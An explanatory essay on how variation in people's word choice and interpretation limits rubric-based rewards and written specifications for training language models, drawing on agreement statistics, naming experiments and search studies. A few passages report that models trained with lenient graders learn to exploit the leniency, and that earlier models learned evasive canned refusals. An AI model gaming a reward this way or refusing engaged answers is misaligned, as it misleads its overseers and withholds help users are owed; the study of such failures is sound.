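# How variation in human word choice limits rubric-based reward and natural-language specifications

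## Rubrics, specifications and how agreement is measured

AI developers train language models partly by describing good responses in ordinary language. A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to score a response. The grader may be a person, but in training it is usually another language model. A specification is a longer document about how a model should behave in general. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Training this way works only if authors choose words that express what they mean and graders interpret those words the same way.

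Suppose a man tells a medical chatbot that he has had a headache for three days and asks whether to worry. Two doctors, Rao and Lind, each write a criterion for a good answer. Rao writes "is appropriately cautious", and Lind writes "tells the user to seek urgent care for fever, a stiff neck or confusion". They may well have the same thing in mind. Both doctors then use Rao's criterion to grade an answer that explains the usual causes, says that most such headaches pass, and suggests seeing a doctor if this one lasts another week. Rao passes the answer, but Lind fails it because it leaves out the warning signs.

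The doctors are invented, but language models have disagreed over the same phrase in an experiment. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The rule to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was one of the five on which the models disagreed most.

### From rubric to reward

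Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and a rubric supplies one through simple arithmetic. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula. For each criterion the grader returns a verdict c, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Each criterion also has a weight w. For a rubric of k criteria:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

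Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3. Pitfall criteria got 0.9 and were phrased positively ("avoids misinformation") so that meeting them adds to the score. With the first three weights, a rubric for the headache question might be scored as follows.

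| Criterion | Weight | Answer A, Rao grading | Answer A, Lind grading | Answer B, either grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is appropriately cautious | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the likely causes | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks which painkillers the user has taken | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | 0.7 / 2.0 = 0.35 | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 |

Answer A is the one the doctors quarrelled over. Answer B lists the warning signs and asks about painkillers, but explains nothing.

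Gunjal and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 16 responses to each prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini grade them. They then updated the model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its group and makes the above-average responses more likely. If the group contained only A and B, training would push the model towards A with Rao as grader and towards B with Lind, even though the two graders disagree about only one phrase. A stricter grader who failed both answers on caution would do less damage than Lind, because both rewards would be 0.5 lower than Rao's and their order would stay the same.

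Rubrics can also take points away. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in the benchmark, written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. In the scoring rule that *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, negative points count in the numerator but only positive points count in the denominator, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give a response the weight of a negative criterion for avoiding the fault, and every reward stays between 0 and 1.

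HealthBench's grader receives one criterion at a time. Much of its prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, explains how to interpret criteria. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the response meets all of them. A criterion that lists examples does not require every example. If a criterion describes a fault and carries negative points, the grader should mark a response that avoids the fault as not meeting the criterion. These instructions were probably written because graders had made mistakes on these points.

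Developers can also give the grader the whole rubric at once and have it return a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of calculating a score from separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it did best overall in their trials. But it doesn't show a verdict for each criterion, so a strange score is harder to trace to the criterion that caused it.

### From specification to training

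A specification is too general to check item by item, so developers have mostly used it to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the classic procedure in *Constitutional AI*. Their constitution had 16 short principles about harmlessness for each of two phases, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

In the first phase, critique and revision, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When one prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then picked a principle at random and had the model use it to criticise the answer, in this case by listing anything harmful, unethical or illegal. Next they had the model rewrite the answer, and the new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated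 these steps, picking a principle at random each time, until they had four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. Finally they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model judged which was better under one randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each option, so the data showed how close each judgment was. They mixed these judgments with human judgments of helpfulness and used them to train a preference model, a network that scores individual responses. They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write higher-scoring responses.

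Bai and colleagues accurately describe this phase as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model. The new model trains on revisions and scores that another model produced by reading the constitution many thousands of times, and never on the text of the constitution itself.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the company's reasons. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have contributed to the Spec and that no single training method implements it. OpenAI lists "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the reasons for revisions. The latest version reorganises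 the guidance around five values because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions. Both companies now ask for more judgment, so more depends on how the reader interprets the text.

### Writing variation and reading variation

Rao and Lind wrote different criteria for what may have been one intention. This is an example of writing variation, which means differences in the words or criteria that people produce for the same intention. They then disagreed over answer A, which is an example of reading variation, or differences in the verdicts that graders reach when they apply the same text to the same case. The famous experiments in which two people rarely choose the same word for the same thing measured writing variation, so their figures are not direct evidence about verdicts.

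Writing variation enters once per text, when an author chooses the criteria, wording and weights. Gunjal and colleagues had language models do this, and the models drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, mostly from a reference answer. Reading variation enters at every verdict. With 16 responses to a prompt and a separate verdict on each criterion, there are 112 to 320 readings each time the prompt comes up. In Constitutional AI, writing variation enters with the choice of principles, and reading variation enters with every critique, revision and comparison.

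Mahmoud and colleagues show that verdicts can depend heavily on the grader, even when the rubrics and responses stay the same. They compared different graders' verdicts with the majority vote of three leading models. On medical prompts, GPT-5 matched the majority on 92.6% of verdicts, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were lenient. It credited a response when the majority did not in 37.1% of verdicts, and did the reverse in only 1.0%. A model trained with such a grader can learn to exploit that leniency. One recurring error, accepting a related but distinct concept in place of the one in the criterion, is an ordinary disagreement about what a word covers.

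Their paper separates grader error from gaps in the rubric, which roughly matches the split between reading and writing. He et al. similarly separate ambiguity that enters when someone writes a rule from ambiguity that enters when someone applies it. Both distinctions match the split only loosely, because vagueness starts in the writing but shows up only in the reading. Removing the vagueness can also make a criterion too narrow. Lind's criterion leaves a grader little to argue about, but it would pass an answer that named the three symptoms and then recommended a dangerous dose of painkillers. Mahmoud et al. found a gap of this general kind even with a strong grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before that training.

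### Measuring agreement

To measure how similarly graders interpret a text, researchers have them apply it independently to the same cases and compare their verdicts. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. It overstates shared understanding of a criterion that most responses pass, because two graders who nearly always say yes will nearly always agree, however they interpret the criterion.

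Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain, it takes the agreement beyond chance that the graders reached and divides it by the most they could have reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters might each pass 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80. If each had passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each rater had passed only half the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

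In the example with a kappa of 0.375, both raters passed 70 answers, both failed 10, and they split on 20, ten each way. Each rater therefore failed 10 of the 20 answers the other failed, and 10 of the 80 the other passed. Kappa here is the difference between those rates, 0.5 minus 0.125. It measures how much you can learn about one rater's verdict from the other's, which in this case is rather little.

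Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives an extreme case in which two people search a text of about 19,000 words for a kind of passage that makes up about 1% of it. If each marks 200 words and their selections don't overlap at all, they still agree on 98% of the text.

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of graders. For each case, it uses the share of pairs of graders who agree. If two of three graders pass an answer, one of the three pairs agrees, so the case scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all cases. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the pooled pass rate of all the graders, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own pass rate. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling when the question is whether another grader could take over the work, as it generally is for a rubric. Many papers call either coefficient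 just "kappa".

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) describes an example in which two observers give the same yes-or-no verdict on 6 of 10 items, and alpha is 0.095, barely above chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa; the 80-of-100 raters have an alpha of 0.378. Alpha has the advantages that it can be calculated when some verdicts are missing and that it can treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 lowers alpha much less than a 1 against a 5. For numerical scores, alpha compares the variance among graders on the same case with the variance of all the scores. This makes it close to reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects what graders have in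 common rather than error.

He and colleagues use another measure, the entropy of a panel's verdicts, which can be calculated from a single case. If a share p of the panel passes a response and a share q fails it, the entropy is −(p log p + q log q). With logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel of five scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97. Entropy can therefore identify the particular conversation on which a panel disagrees about how to apply a rule. But it does not correct for chance, and a rule that every response passes gets the best possible score, 0, even though it does not distinguish between responses.

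By a convention dating back to Krippendorff, agreement values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. On a looser scale from medicine, 0.375 would be "fair". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". A high overall figure can also hide low agreement on some of the items. Artstein reports a project in which four people rated how coherent a computer character's replies were, with an alpha of 0.786. On replies where the character was dodging the question, about half the total, alpha was 0.097. The overall figure for a rubric with eleven criteria could hide an unreadable criterion in the same way.

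### Agreement on the wrong reading

Suppose Rao and Lind resolve their disagreement by treating "appropriately cautious" as "sends the user to a doctor". Their kappa rises to 1, and the chatbot learns to send every user with a headache to a doctor. These statistics all compare graders with one another, not with what the author meant. Disagreement proves that someone has misread the text or that the text is unfit for its purpose, but agreement doesn't prove that the text is clear or that the graders read it correctly. Artstein and Poesio warn that coders can share a deviant reading of their guidelines, and that long-standing collaborators may agree because they know what the project is for, without following the written instructions.

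For a similar reason, close agreement among language-model graders is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read the rules broadly. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of errors in a weak grader and a strong one, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

People do this too. Before their work on constitutions, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless of two responses. The researchers think the workers probably favored canned refusals, which are harmless, and thereby taught the earlier models to be evasive. They later told workers that when responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question. Kappa would not have revealed the problem, because workers who all read "harmless" literally would have agreed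 almost perfectly.

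## Laboratory experiments on how people name things

The best-known measurements of variation in word choice come from Bell Laboratories, where four psychologists wanted to know why new users of a computer system so often typed words it did not recognise. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) reported in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* that two people chose the same term for the same thing less than 20 percent of the time in all five domains they studied. They calculated that a system that accepts only its designer's favourite word will fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

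The same four psychologists had described their methods at length in *Statistical Semantics*, an article in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). The article gives five figures from four data sets, because they analysed one set in two ways.

| Things to name | Who named them | What counted as the name | Naming agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kinds of text correction | 48 secretarial and high school students | Main verb of an instruction to another typist | 0.07 (grouped into 5 operations) or 0.11 (all 25) |
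| 50 common objects, cities, people and ideas | 337 university students | First content word of a description meant to let someone guess the object | 0.12 |
| 64 items from a swap-and-sale list | 30 homemakers | Most specific category, such as "apples" for Red Delicious apples | 0.14 |
| 188 main-course recipes | 24 cooks | First of three to seven index terms | 0.18 |

The text corrections combined five operations (insert, delete, move, change and transpose) with five units of text, from a blank space to a paragraph. The researchers stripped word endings from the descriptions, categories and index terms, so "apple" and "apples" counted as the same word.

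Only eight of the 439 people who supplied names were experts, although summaries of this work often describe the participants that way. The eight taught cooking classes and took part in the recipe study. The other 16 cooks in that study were local homemakers whom the researchers classed as intermediates or novices. Agreement was 0.11 when experts chose index terms for other experts and 0.32 when novices chose them for other novices. Each of those groups had only four people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the data suggests that expertise gives people a common vocabulary. The eight experts used 303 different words for the recipes, compared with 252 for the novices and 220 for the intermediates.

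### Calculating naming agreement

Suppose a share p₁ of people call something by one word, a share p₂ by another, and so on. Two people both choose the first word with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up the same product for every word gives the probability that they match:

naming agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If ten people name the operation of taking a word out of a text, four might say "delete", three "remove", two "erase" and one "omit". Naming agreement is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. This slightly overestimates agreement in the wider population because it includes drawing the same person twice, which always produces a match. The Bell researchers counted only pairs of different people. There are 90 such ordered pairs here, and the words match in 20 of them (12 for "delete", 6 for "remove" and 2 for "erase"), which gives 0.22.

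The sum of squares also limits how well any single name can do. If the most popular word has a share p, then p² is one of the terms in the sum, so p can't be larger than the square root of naming agreement. In the five analyses, this means the best single name could match the choices of at most 27 to 42 percent of users. The researchers also picked the most popular name for each thing from half of their data and tested it on the other half, where it matched 15 to 31 percent of what people said. That is roughly twice as good as one person's guess, but it is still a poor result, and an expert couldn't choose a better name.

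People were not very consistent even in their own word choice. Each kind of text correction came up twice, and the probability that a typist used the same verb both times was 0.34. The probability that two different typists used the same verb was 0.08. An author who writes rubrics for similar prompts on different days will presumably vary in the same way.

### Aliases and their cost

The obvious remedy is to let the system accept several words for each thing. If it accepts three words, each suggested by one person, it recognises 21 to 45 percent of users' first attempts. With the three most popular words, the rate rises to between 37 and 58 percent. The Bell group, quoted in *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”* (Durusau, 2010), puts the gain from long, weighted lists of aliases at threefold to fivefold.

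Each name added to the list improves coverage less than the one before, because a few words are common and many are rare. Fifteen names for each common object covered only 60 to 80 percent of the words people used.

Aliases also make words ambiguous. The typists used "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 for transposing it, 30 each for inserting and moving it, and 22 for deleting it. A system that accepted "change" for all five operations would recognise more instructions but correctly identify the intended operation in few of them. From these counts, two uses of "change" refer to the same operation 22 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from picking among the five at random. "Reverse" came up only 27 times, but it always meant transpose.

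Averaged over all the verbs, two uses of the same word referred to the same operation 41 percent of the time. When the researchers distinguished all 25 corrections, the figure fell to 15 percent. Brennan (1996) cites this second result in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* as showing that, in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15 percent of the time. The figure is correct but understates how well the verbs identified the operation, because deleting a word and deleting a line counted as different commands, and the researchers had kept only the verb from each instruction. A verb that identified the operation perfectly but did not indicate the unit, such as a word or a line, would have scored 20 percent.

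The rate was 62 percent for the items for sale, whose names were often short phrases, 52 percent for the common objects and 13 percent for the recipes. Things that people judged to be similar shared names more often than random pairs did, so names are ambiguous mostly where fine distinctions are needed. Popular words also tended to be slightly less precise than rare ones. Adding a rare alias is therefore fairly safe, and safer than adding a popular word that already has other uses.

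A designer can avoid ambiguity by giving each thing a different name, but newcomers then fail more often because many things have to take their second-best name. For recipes, this requirement lowered the success rate of a designer's single guess from 18 to 9 percent.

The researchers preferred to accept every word that anyone had used and show the user a menu of the three most likely meanings. They estimated that this would find the right common object 58 to 88 percent of the time and the right recipe 26 to 46 percent of the time. The menu matters as much as the aliases, because users correct the system's wrong guesses by choosing from it. When a language model grades thousands of responses during training, the rubric's author isn't there to choose between meanings, so the model picks one meaning of an ambiguous criterion and grades by it.

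### Producing a name and understanding one

People can understand descriptions they would not have written themselves. In a follow-up to the common-object study, 25 people each read 150 of the students' descriptions and guessed the object, without a list of possible answers. They were right about 80 percent of the time, although the first words of those descriptions had an agreement of only 0.12.

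The two results are compatible because the naming figure was calculated from only one word of each description, and the descriptions averaged eight words. Of the descriptions of a robin, 21 began with "bird", 7 with "red" and 4 with "small". "Small red bird" and "bird, small and red" would count as a mismatch, although most readers would identify the robin from either. Readers could also use common knowledge of which objects people are likely to mean.

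In more recent experiments, reported in *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021), 234 students and professional developers read programming scenarios and named variables and functions or explained names supplied by the researchers. Across 47 versions of the naming questions, the median probability that two people would choose the same name was 6.9 percent, with a range from about 2 to 65 percent. These figures use the uncorrected formula, which matters when almost every answer is different. The median question, about recording where a mouse has been in a maze, had 35 answers, and the correction lowers its probability from 6.9 to 4.2 percent.

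Two later experiments had similar results. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) reports a median of 4.9 percent, and *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) reports a median of 6.0 percent. All of these figures are for complete names, often of several words, so one extra word makes two names a mismatch. The figures are therefore not evidence that programmers vary more than typists or cooks.

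People agreed much more when Feitelson and colleagues asked them what a name meant. Of 100 people, 98 said that a function called arrangeFilesByName sorts a list of files. They disagreed about what it returns, with most expecting a sorted list and 29 thinking it might return nothing. Everyone understood that a function called pay, which takes hours and a rate, concerned paying for work. But 49 thought it calculated the amount and 36 thought it transferred the money, so a developer who guessed wrong could make a payment by mistake. Two developers drawn at random would agree on what it does about half the time.

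The researchers also wrote a deliberately ambiguous function, resize(factor), which applies to an image. When they asked participants for the line of code that updates the width, 60 percent multiplied the width by the factor, 22 percent set the width equal to the factor, 5 percent divided by it and 4 percent used its square root. Participants interpreted the function differently at the level of detail that a computer needs to act. A pass-or-fail verdict needs a similar level of detail, as Rao and Lind's quarrel over "appropriately cautious" showed.

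Names in the study differed in which concepts people included and which words they used for them. When asked to name the maximum number of benefit points a credit card customer could earn in a month, some people wrote "benefit" where others wrote "treat", "gift" or "bonus", and some left out the month. In a rubric, a synonym may have little effect on the verdicts, but leaving out a concept changes what the grader checks. Two doctors who write the same number of criteria in similar words could therefore still reward different answers.

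Feitelson and colleagues also found that people borrow words from the question. Practically all the participants who read the scenario in English, where it contained the word "benefit", used that word in their names. Others, mostly native Hebrew speakers, read it in Hebrew, and their English names were more varied. Rubric authors who work from the same reference answer, as the language models did for Gunjal and colleagues, will probably borrow words from it too, so their criteria may look more alike than their judgments are.

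### Agreement within a conversation

Naming experiments isolate people from one another, but when people talk, their words converge, a process psychologists call lexical entrainment. Brennan describes experiments with Herbert Clark in which pairs of people who could not see each other had to arrange identical sets of picture cards in the same order. People in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only about 10 percent of the time, similar to the rate in the Bell data.

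The experiments tracked what people called the pictures on four cards, which showed a shoe, a dog, a car and a fish. At first each was the only one of its kind, so "the dog" was enough. Then the researchers added more shoes, dogs, cars and fish, and people had to be more specific. Finally the researchers brought back the original set. "The dog" was enough again, but 46 to 52 percent of the time people kept exactly the term they had been using, even though they had mentioned 11 other objects on average in between. Speakers therefore did not always choose the shortest term that would do. Only exact repeats counted, so "the big red dog with the tongue" did not match "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out".

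Brennan and Clark explain this with the "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement between two people to think of an object in a particular way. Two further results support this explanation. People who had used the longer terms for more rounds were more likely to keep them, and people who had changed partners were more likely to drop them. For example, one speaker told a new partner that a card showed "a fish with different colors". The partner interrupted to say yes, and from then on the pair just said "fish".

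Explicit correction speeds up this convergence. Brennan and three colleagues had people ask questions of a simulated database. If someone asked which college Aida attended, the system sometimes answered that "the school Aida attends is Williams", and sometimes first asked whether "college" meant "school". In a typed version, people adopted the system's word at the next opportunity 94 percent of the time after the explicit question, compared with 37 percent when the system changed the word without comment. In a spoken version, the rates were 88 and 58 percent. The effect faded somewhat if people talked about other things first.

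A team that drafts a rubric together can form such pacts. Its members may agree on what they mean by "cautious" after arguing over a dozen examples, but the rubric contains only the word. A grader who was not in the room is like the new partner, but cannot interrupt to ask what the word means. These pacts may explain some of the misleading agreement among long-standing collaborators that Artstein and Poesio warn about.

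### The boundaries of a label

People can agree on a word's typical meaning and still disagree about where it stops applying. The linguist William Labov demonstrated this in *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973). He showed people drawings of vessels that differed in shape and proportion and asked them to name each one. When a vessel had a handle and was about as wide as it was deep, almost everyone called it a cup. As the vessels became wider, people gradually shifted from "cup" to "bowl", but there was no width at which everyone switched. Other changes in shape led people to use "mug" and "vase".

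When Labov asked people to imagine the vessels filled with mashed potatoes, they began to say "bowl" at narrower widths, and when they imagined coffee, they kept saying "cup" for wider vessels. The drawings were the same, so a fixed definition based on shape would have missed part of how people use the words.

Labov's participants produced names, but his task is closer to grading than the Bell tasks are, because it finds cases where people who know a word disagree about whether it applies. It also suggests that agreement on a criterion depends heavily on which responses are in the test. If the test had only obvious cups and obvious bowls, "cup" would look perfectly clear. In training, the responses to a prompt all come from the same model, so many of them are probably about equally cautious. If they lie near a criterion's boundary, the criterion may do badly in training even if it did well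 in a test on varied answers.

### Learning names that nobody would choose

A low rate of spontaneous agreement does less harm if people can learn the words. Landauer, Galotti and Hartwell (1983) tested this in two studies, reported in *Natural command names and initial learning*. The first study collected the typists' instructions that later became the text-editing data in the Bell article. For 24 of the 25 corrections, the command in the Unix text editor ed was not the word that typists used most. For deleting, for example, typists preferred "omit".

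In the second study, typists with no computer experience spent two hours learning small text editors with different sets of commands. Using natural names, meaning those people had often chosen in the first study, made little difference to performance. According to a later article in the Bell System Technical Journal, even unrelated random names did little or no harm. Learners did much better when operations that required different syntax had different names. Landauer and colleagues caution that they tested only the first stage of learning, with few commands. The Bell article argues that occasional users of large systems can't be expected to learn a special vocabulary.

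This is a reason for rubric writers not to spend long looking for the most natural word. If they can define a term and teach it to the grader, an odd word may work as well as a popular one, and giving separate requirements separate names may matter more. However, a typist who enters the wrong command can see that the text has not changed as intended, but a grader who misreads "appropriately cautious" won't find out unless someone checks the verdicts.

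### From names to rubrics

If ten doctors each write a rubric for the headache question from the previous section, few of their criteria will share the same wording, even if they would all approve of the same answer. The naming experiments support this prediction well, since word choice varied among typists, students, cooks and programmers, and on very different tasks. So counting shared words is a bad way to tell whether two rubrics agree.

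The 80 to 90 percent failure rate applies to a system that recognises only an exact word, so it does not carry over to graders. A language model that grades against the criterion "tells the user to seek urgent care" can also credit an answer that says to go to the emergency room. Its errors come from accepting too many or too few phrasings as equivalent, which the Bell group did not study.

Their figures for how often two uses of a word referred to the same thing, between 13 and 62 percent, come closer to measuring reading variation. But the researchers calculated them from words people had produced, and never asked anyone what a given word covered. The figures also depend on how many things there were to choose from. Two people guessing blindly would pick the same recipe from 188 about once in 200 tries, while two graders who each pass half the answers at random would agree half the time.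 Neither kind of naming figure can be simply converted into a kappa, and finding out whether the figures can predict a loss of reward requires a calculation.

Naming tasks may understate the variation among people who write rubrics. Every participant at Bell had a specific object to describe. The researchers excluded people who don't quite know what they are looking for, because they could not reliably create that state of mind or judge whether a system had satisfied someone in it. People who write rubrics and specifications are often in that state. For example, they know roughly what a good answer to a frightened patient is like, and decide on the details as they write.

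The experiments also suggest why authors overlook the problem. Each person thinks of only one or two of the many possible words, so the Bell researchers find it unsurprising that people greatly overrate how obvious their own choices are. An author who rereads a criterion and finds it clear has therefore learned little about how others will read it. People who search large document collections face the same difficulty, because they have to guess which words the writers used.

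## Field studies of search and indexing

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how wrong guesses about words affected searches for lawyers preparing the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. It tested STAIRS, an IBM system that could find any word in the case's files, which held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

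The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could have the paralegals search again as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents, the share the lawyers considered essential to the defence.

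Blair and Maron measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, averaged 79 percent. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves, averaged 20 percent. Only one of the 40 searches reached the lawyers' target. To estimate recall, the researchers drew random samples only from parts of the files where they expected to find missed documents, so true recall may have been even lower. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing where the documents came from.

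Many of the documents the search missed used other words. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics of the people involved called it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and one set of minutes began with a speaker remarking that everyone knew why they were there. The search was therefore incomplete and biased towards documents by people with one view of the event.

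In another case the researchers looked for documents on "trap correction" and found that other authors called it "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They gave up after a 40-hour week of searching, with no reason to think they had found all the names.

Searchers also missed relevant documents when they narrowed their searches. Some single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals required several words at once to keep the results manageable. Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with invented probabilities. If a searcher thinks of a word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, the searcher finds the document with that word with probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. For a second word, the probability might be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. Requiring both words lowers the probability to 0.42 × 0.30,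 or about 0.13. If the search requires five words and both probabilities are 0.7 for each word, the result is below 0.03. The calculation exaggerates the loss because it treats the words as independent, and words about the same subject tend to occur together.

### Why the searchers did not notice

The lawyers saw only the documents their searches found, about four in five of which were relevant, and had no indication of what was missing. They knew the case well, but people recognise a document much more easily than they recall it, and the lawyers could not remember all 350,000 pages. Blair and Maron needed six months and almost half a million dollars to measure how much the searches had missed.

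When the researchers secretly gave the lawyers the same documents several times, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent, so those judgments were not the problem. The lawyers could recognize the documents they wanted but could not predict how other people had written about the subject. Having the lawyers search for themselves, without the paralegals, did not clearly help either. On five requests that the lawyers searched again, their average recall was 15.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

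Rubric authors can overlook good answers in the same way. If they check only the highest-reward responses, they may notice answers that earned undeserved credit, but they won't see the good answers that their criteria failed to credit.

It is less clear how much of the missing 80 percent was due to word choice. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) points out that Blair and Maron gave examples of each cause but no figures. Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic search, replied that their result was typical of working systems and even rather good. Wilfrid Lancaster's earlier study of MEDLARS, a medical database with human indexers, had found an average recall of 58 percent. He traced 37 percent of the missed documents to indexing and 35 percent to searching, counting some under more than one cause.

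### Indexers with a shared vocabulary

Indexers read a document and assign it subject terms, often from a fixed list, so that searchers don't have to guess the author's words. To test their consistency, researchers have two indexers work on the same document. *A study of indexer consistency* (Hurwitz, 1969) compared the number of identical terms with the total number assigned. Researchers use different formulas, which can give different scores for the same pair of indexers. If two indexers assign ten terms each and have five in common, dividing the five shared terms by the 15 different terms gives 33 percent, while dividing by the average of ten terms per indexer gives 50 percent.

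Saracevic cites a 1969 study that found indexing consistency of 24 percent by one measure and 41 percent by another, and a 2006 study that found 38 and 49.5 percent. Reich and Biever (1991) found in *Indexing consistency* that two organisations using the same thesaurus agreed on only 24 percent of terms in one sample and 45 percent in another. A thesaurus can stop one indexer from writing "car" where another writes "automobile", but the indexers still have to decide what the document is about and how much detail to record. Reich and Biever attribute the mismatches partly to these choices, and partly to different policies and a very specific vocabulary.

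Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, also found low consistency, but the figures differed clearly depending on whether she counted matching terms, concepts or aspects of the subject. A list of approved phrases for rubrics would probably have a similar limit.

Indexing also involves reading variation, because an indexer has to decide whether a term applies. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* collects error rates for the US National Library of Medicine, whose professional indexers followed written guidelines. They missed only about 3 percent of randomised controlled trials. Error rates were much higher for narrower labels, under both human and automated indexing. Of the articles labelled "overdiagnosis", 26.8 percent were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment, and 46.7 percent of those labelled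 as adaptive clinical trials were wrongly labelled. The language-model graders that Mahmoud and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake.

### Disagreement about relevance

To test a search system, somebody has to decide which documents are relevant to each request. This is close to grading, since the assessor applies a short written request to one document after another. In the first known attempt at such a test, which Saracevic recounts, two organisations with rival indexing systems ran the same 98 requests in the 1950s. The test failed because they could not agree on which results were relevant. Even after each reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, their rate of agreement was only 30.9 percent. Later tests generally avoided this dispute by using a single judge for each request.

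Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, asked whether these disagreements affect comparisons between search systems. She worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, a long series of tests in which research teams search the same documents. For each of 49 requests, the person who wrote it had already judged the documents. Two other assessors then independently judged up to 200 documents that the writer had called relevant and 200 that the writer had rejected.

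Researchers in this field usually measure agreement between two assessors by overlap, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. Voorhees found overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between the original assessor and each of the other two. The overlap among all three was 0.30, but this isn't comparable with the other figures because a three-way overlap can never be higher than the overlap between any two of the same assessors.

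Even the two-way figures are too high for the full set of documents. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) explains that the second round covered most of the documents the first assessor had called relevant but only about 14 percent of the rejected ones, so it could have missed disagreements among the rest. Correcting for this lowers the overlaps to about 0.30 and 0.35. The paper estimates the following shares for the original assessor and one of the others, averaged over the requests.

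| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original assessor: relevant | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Original assessor: not relevant | 4.8% | 87.0% |

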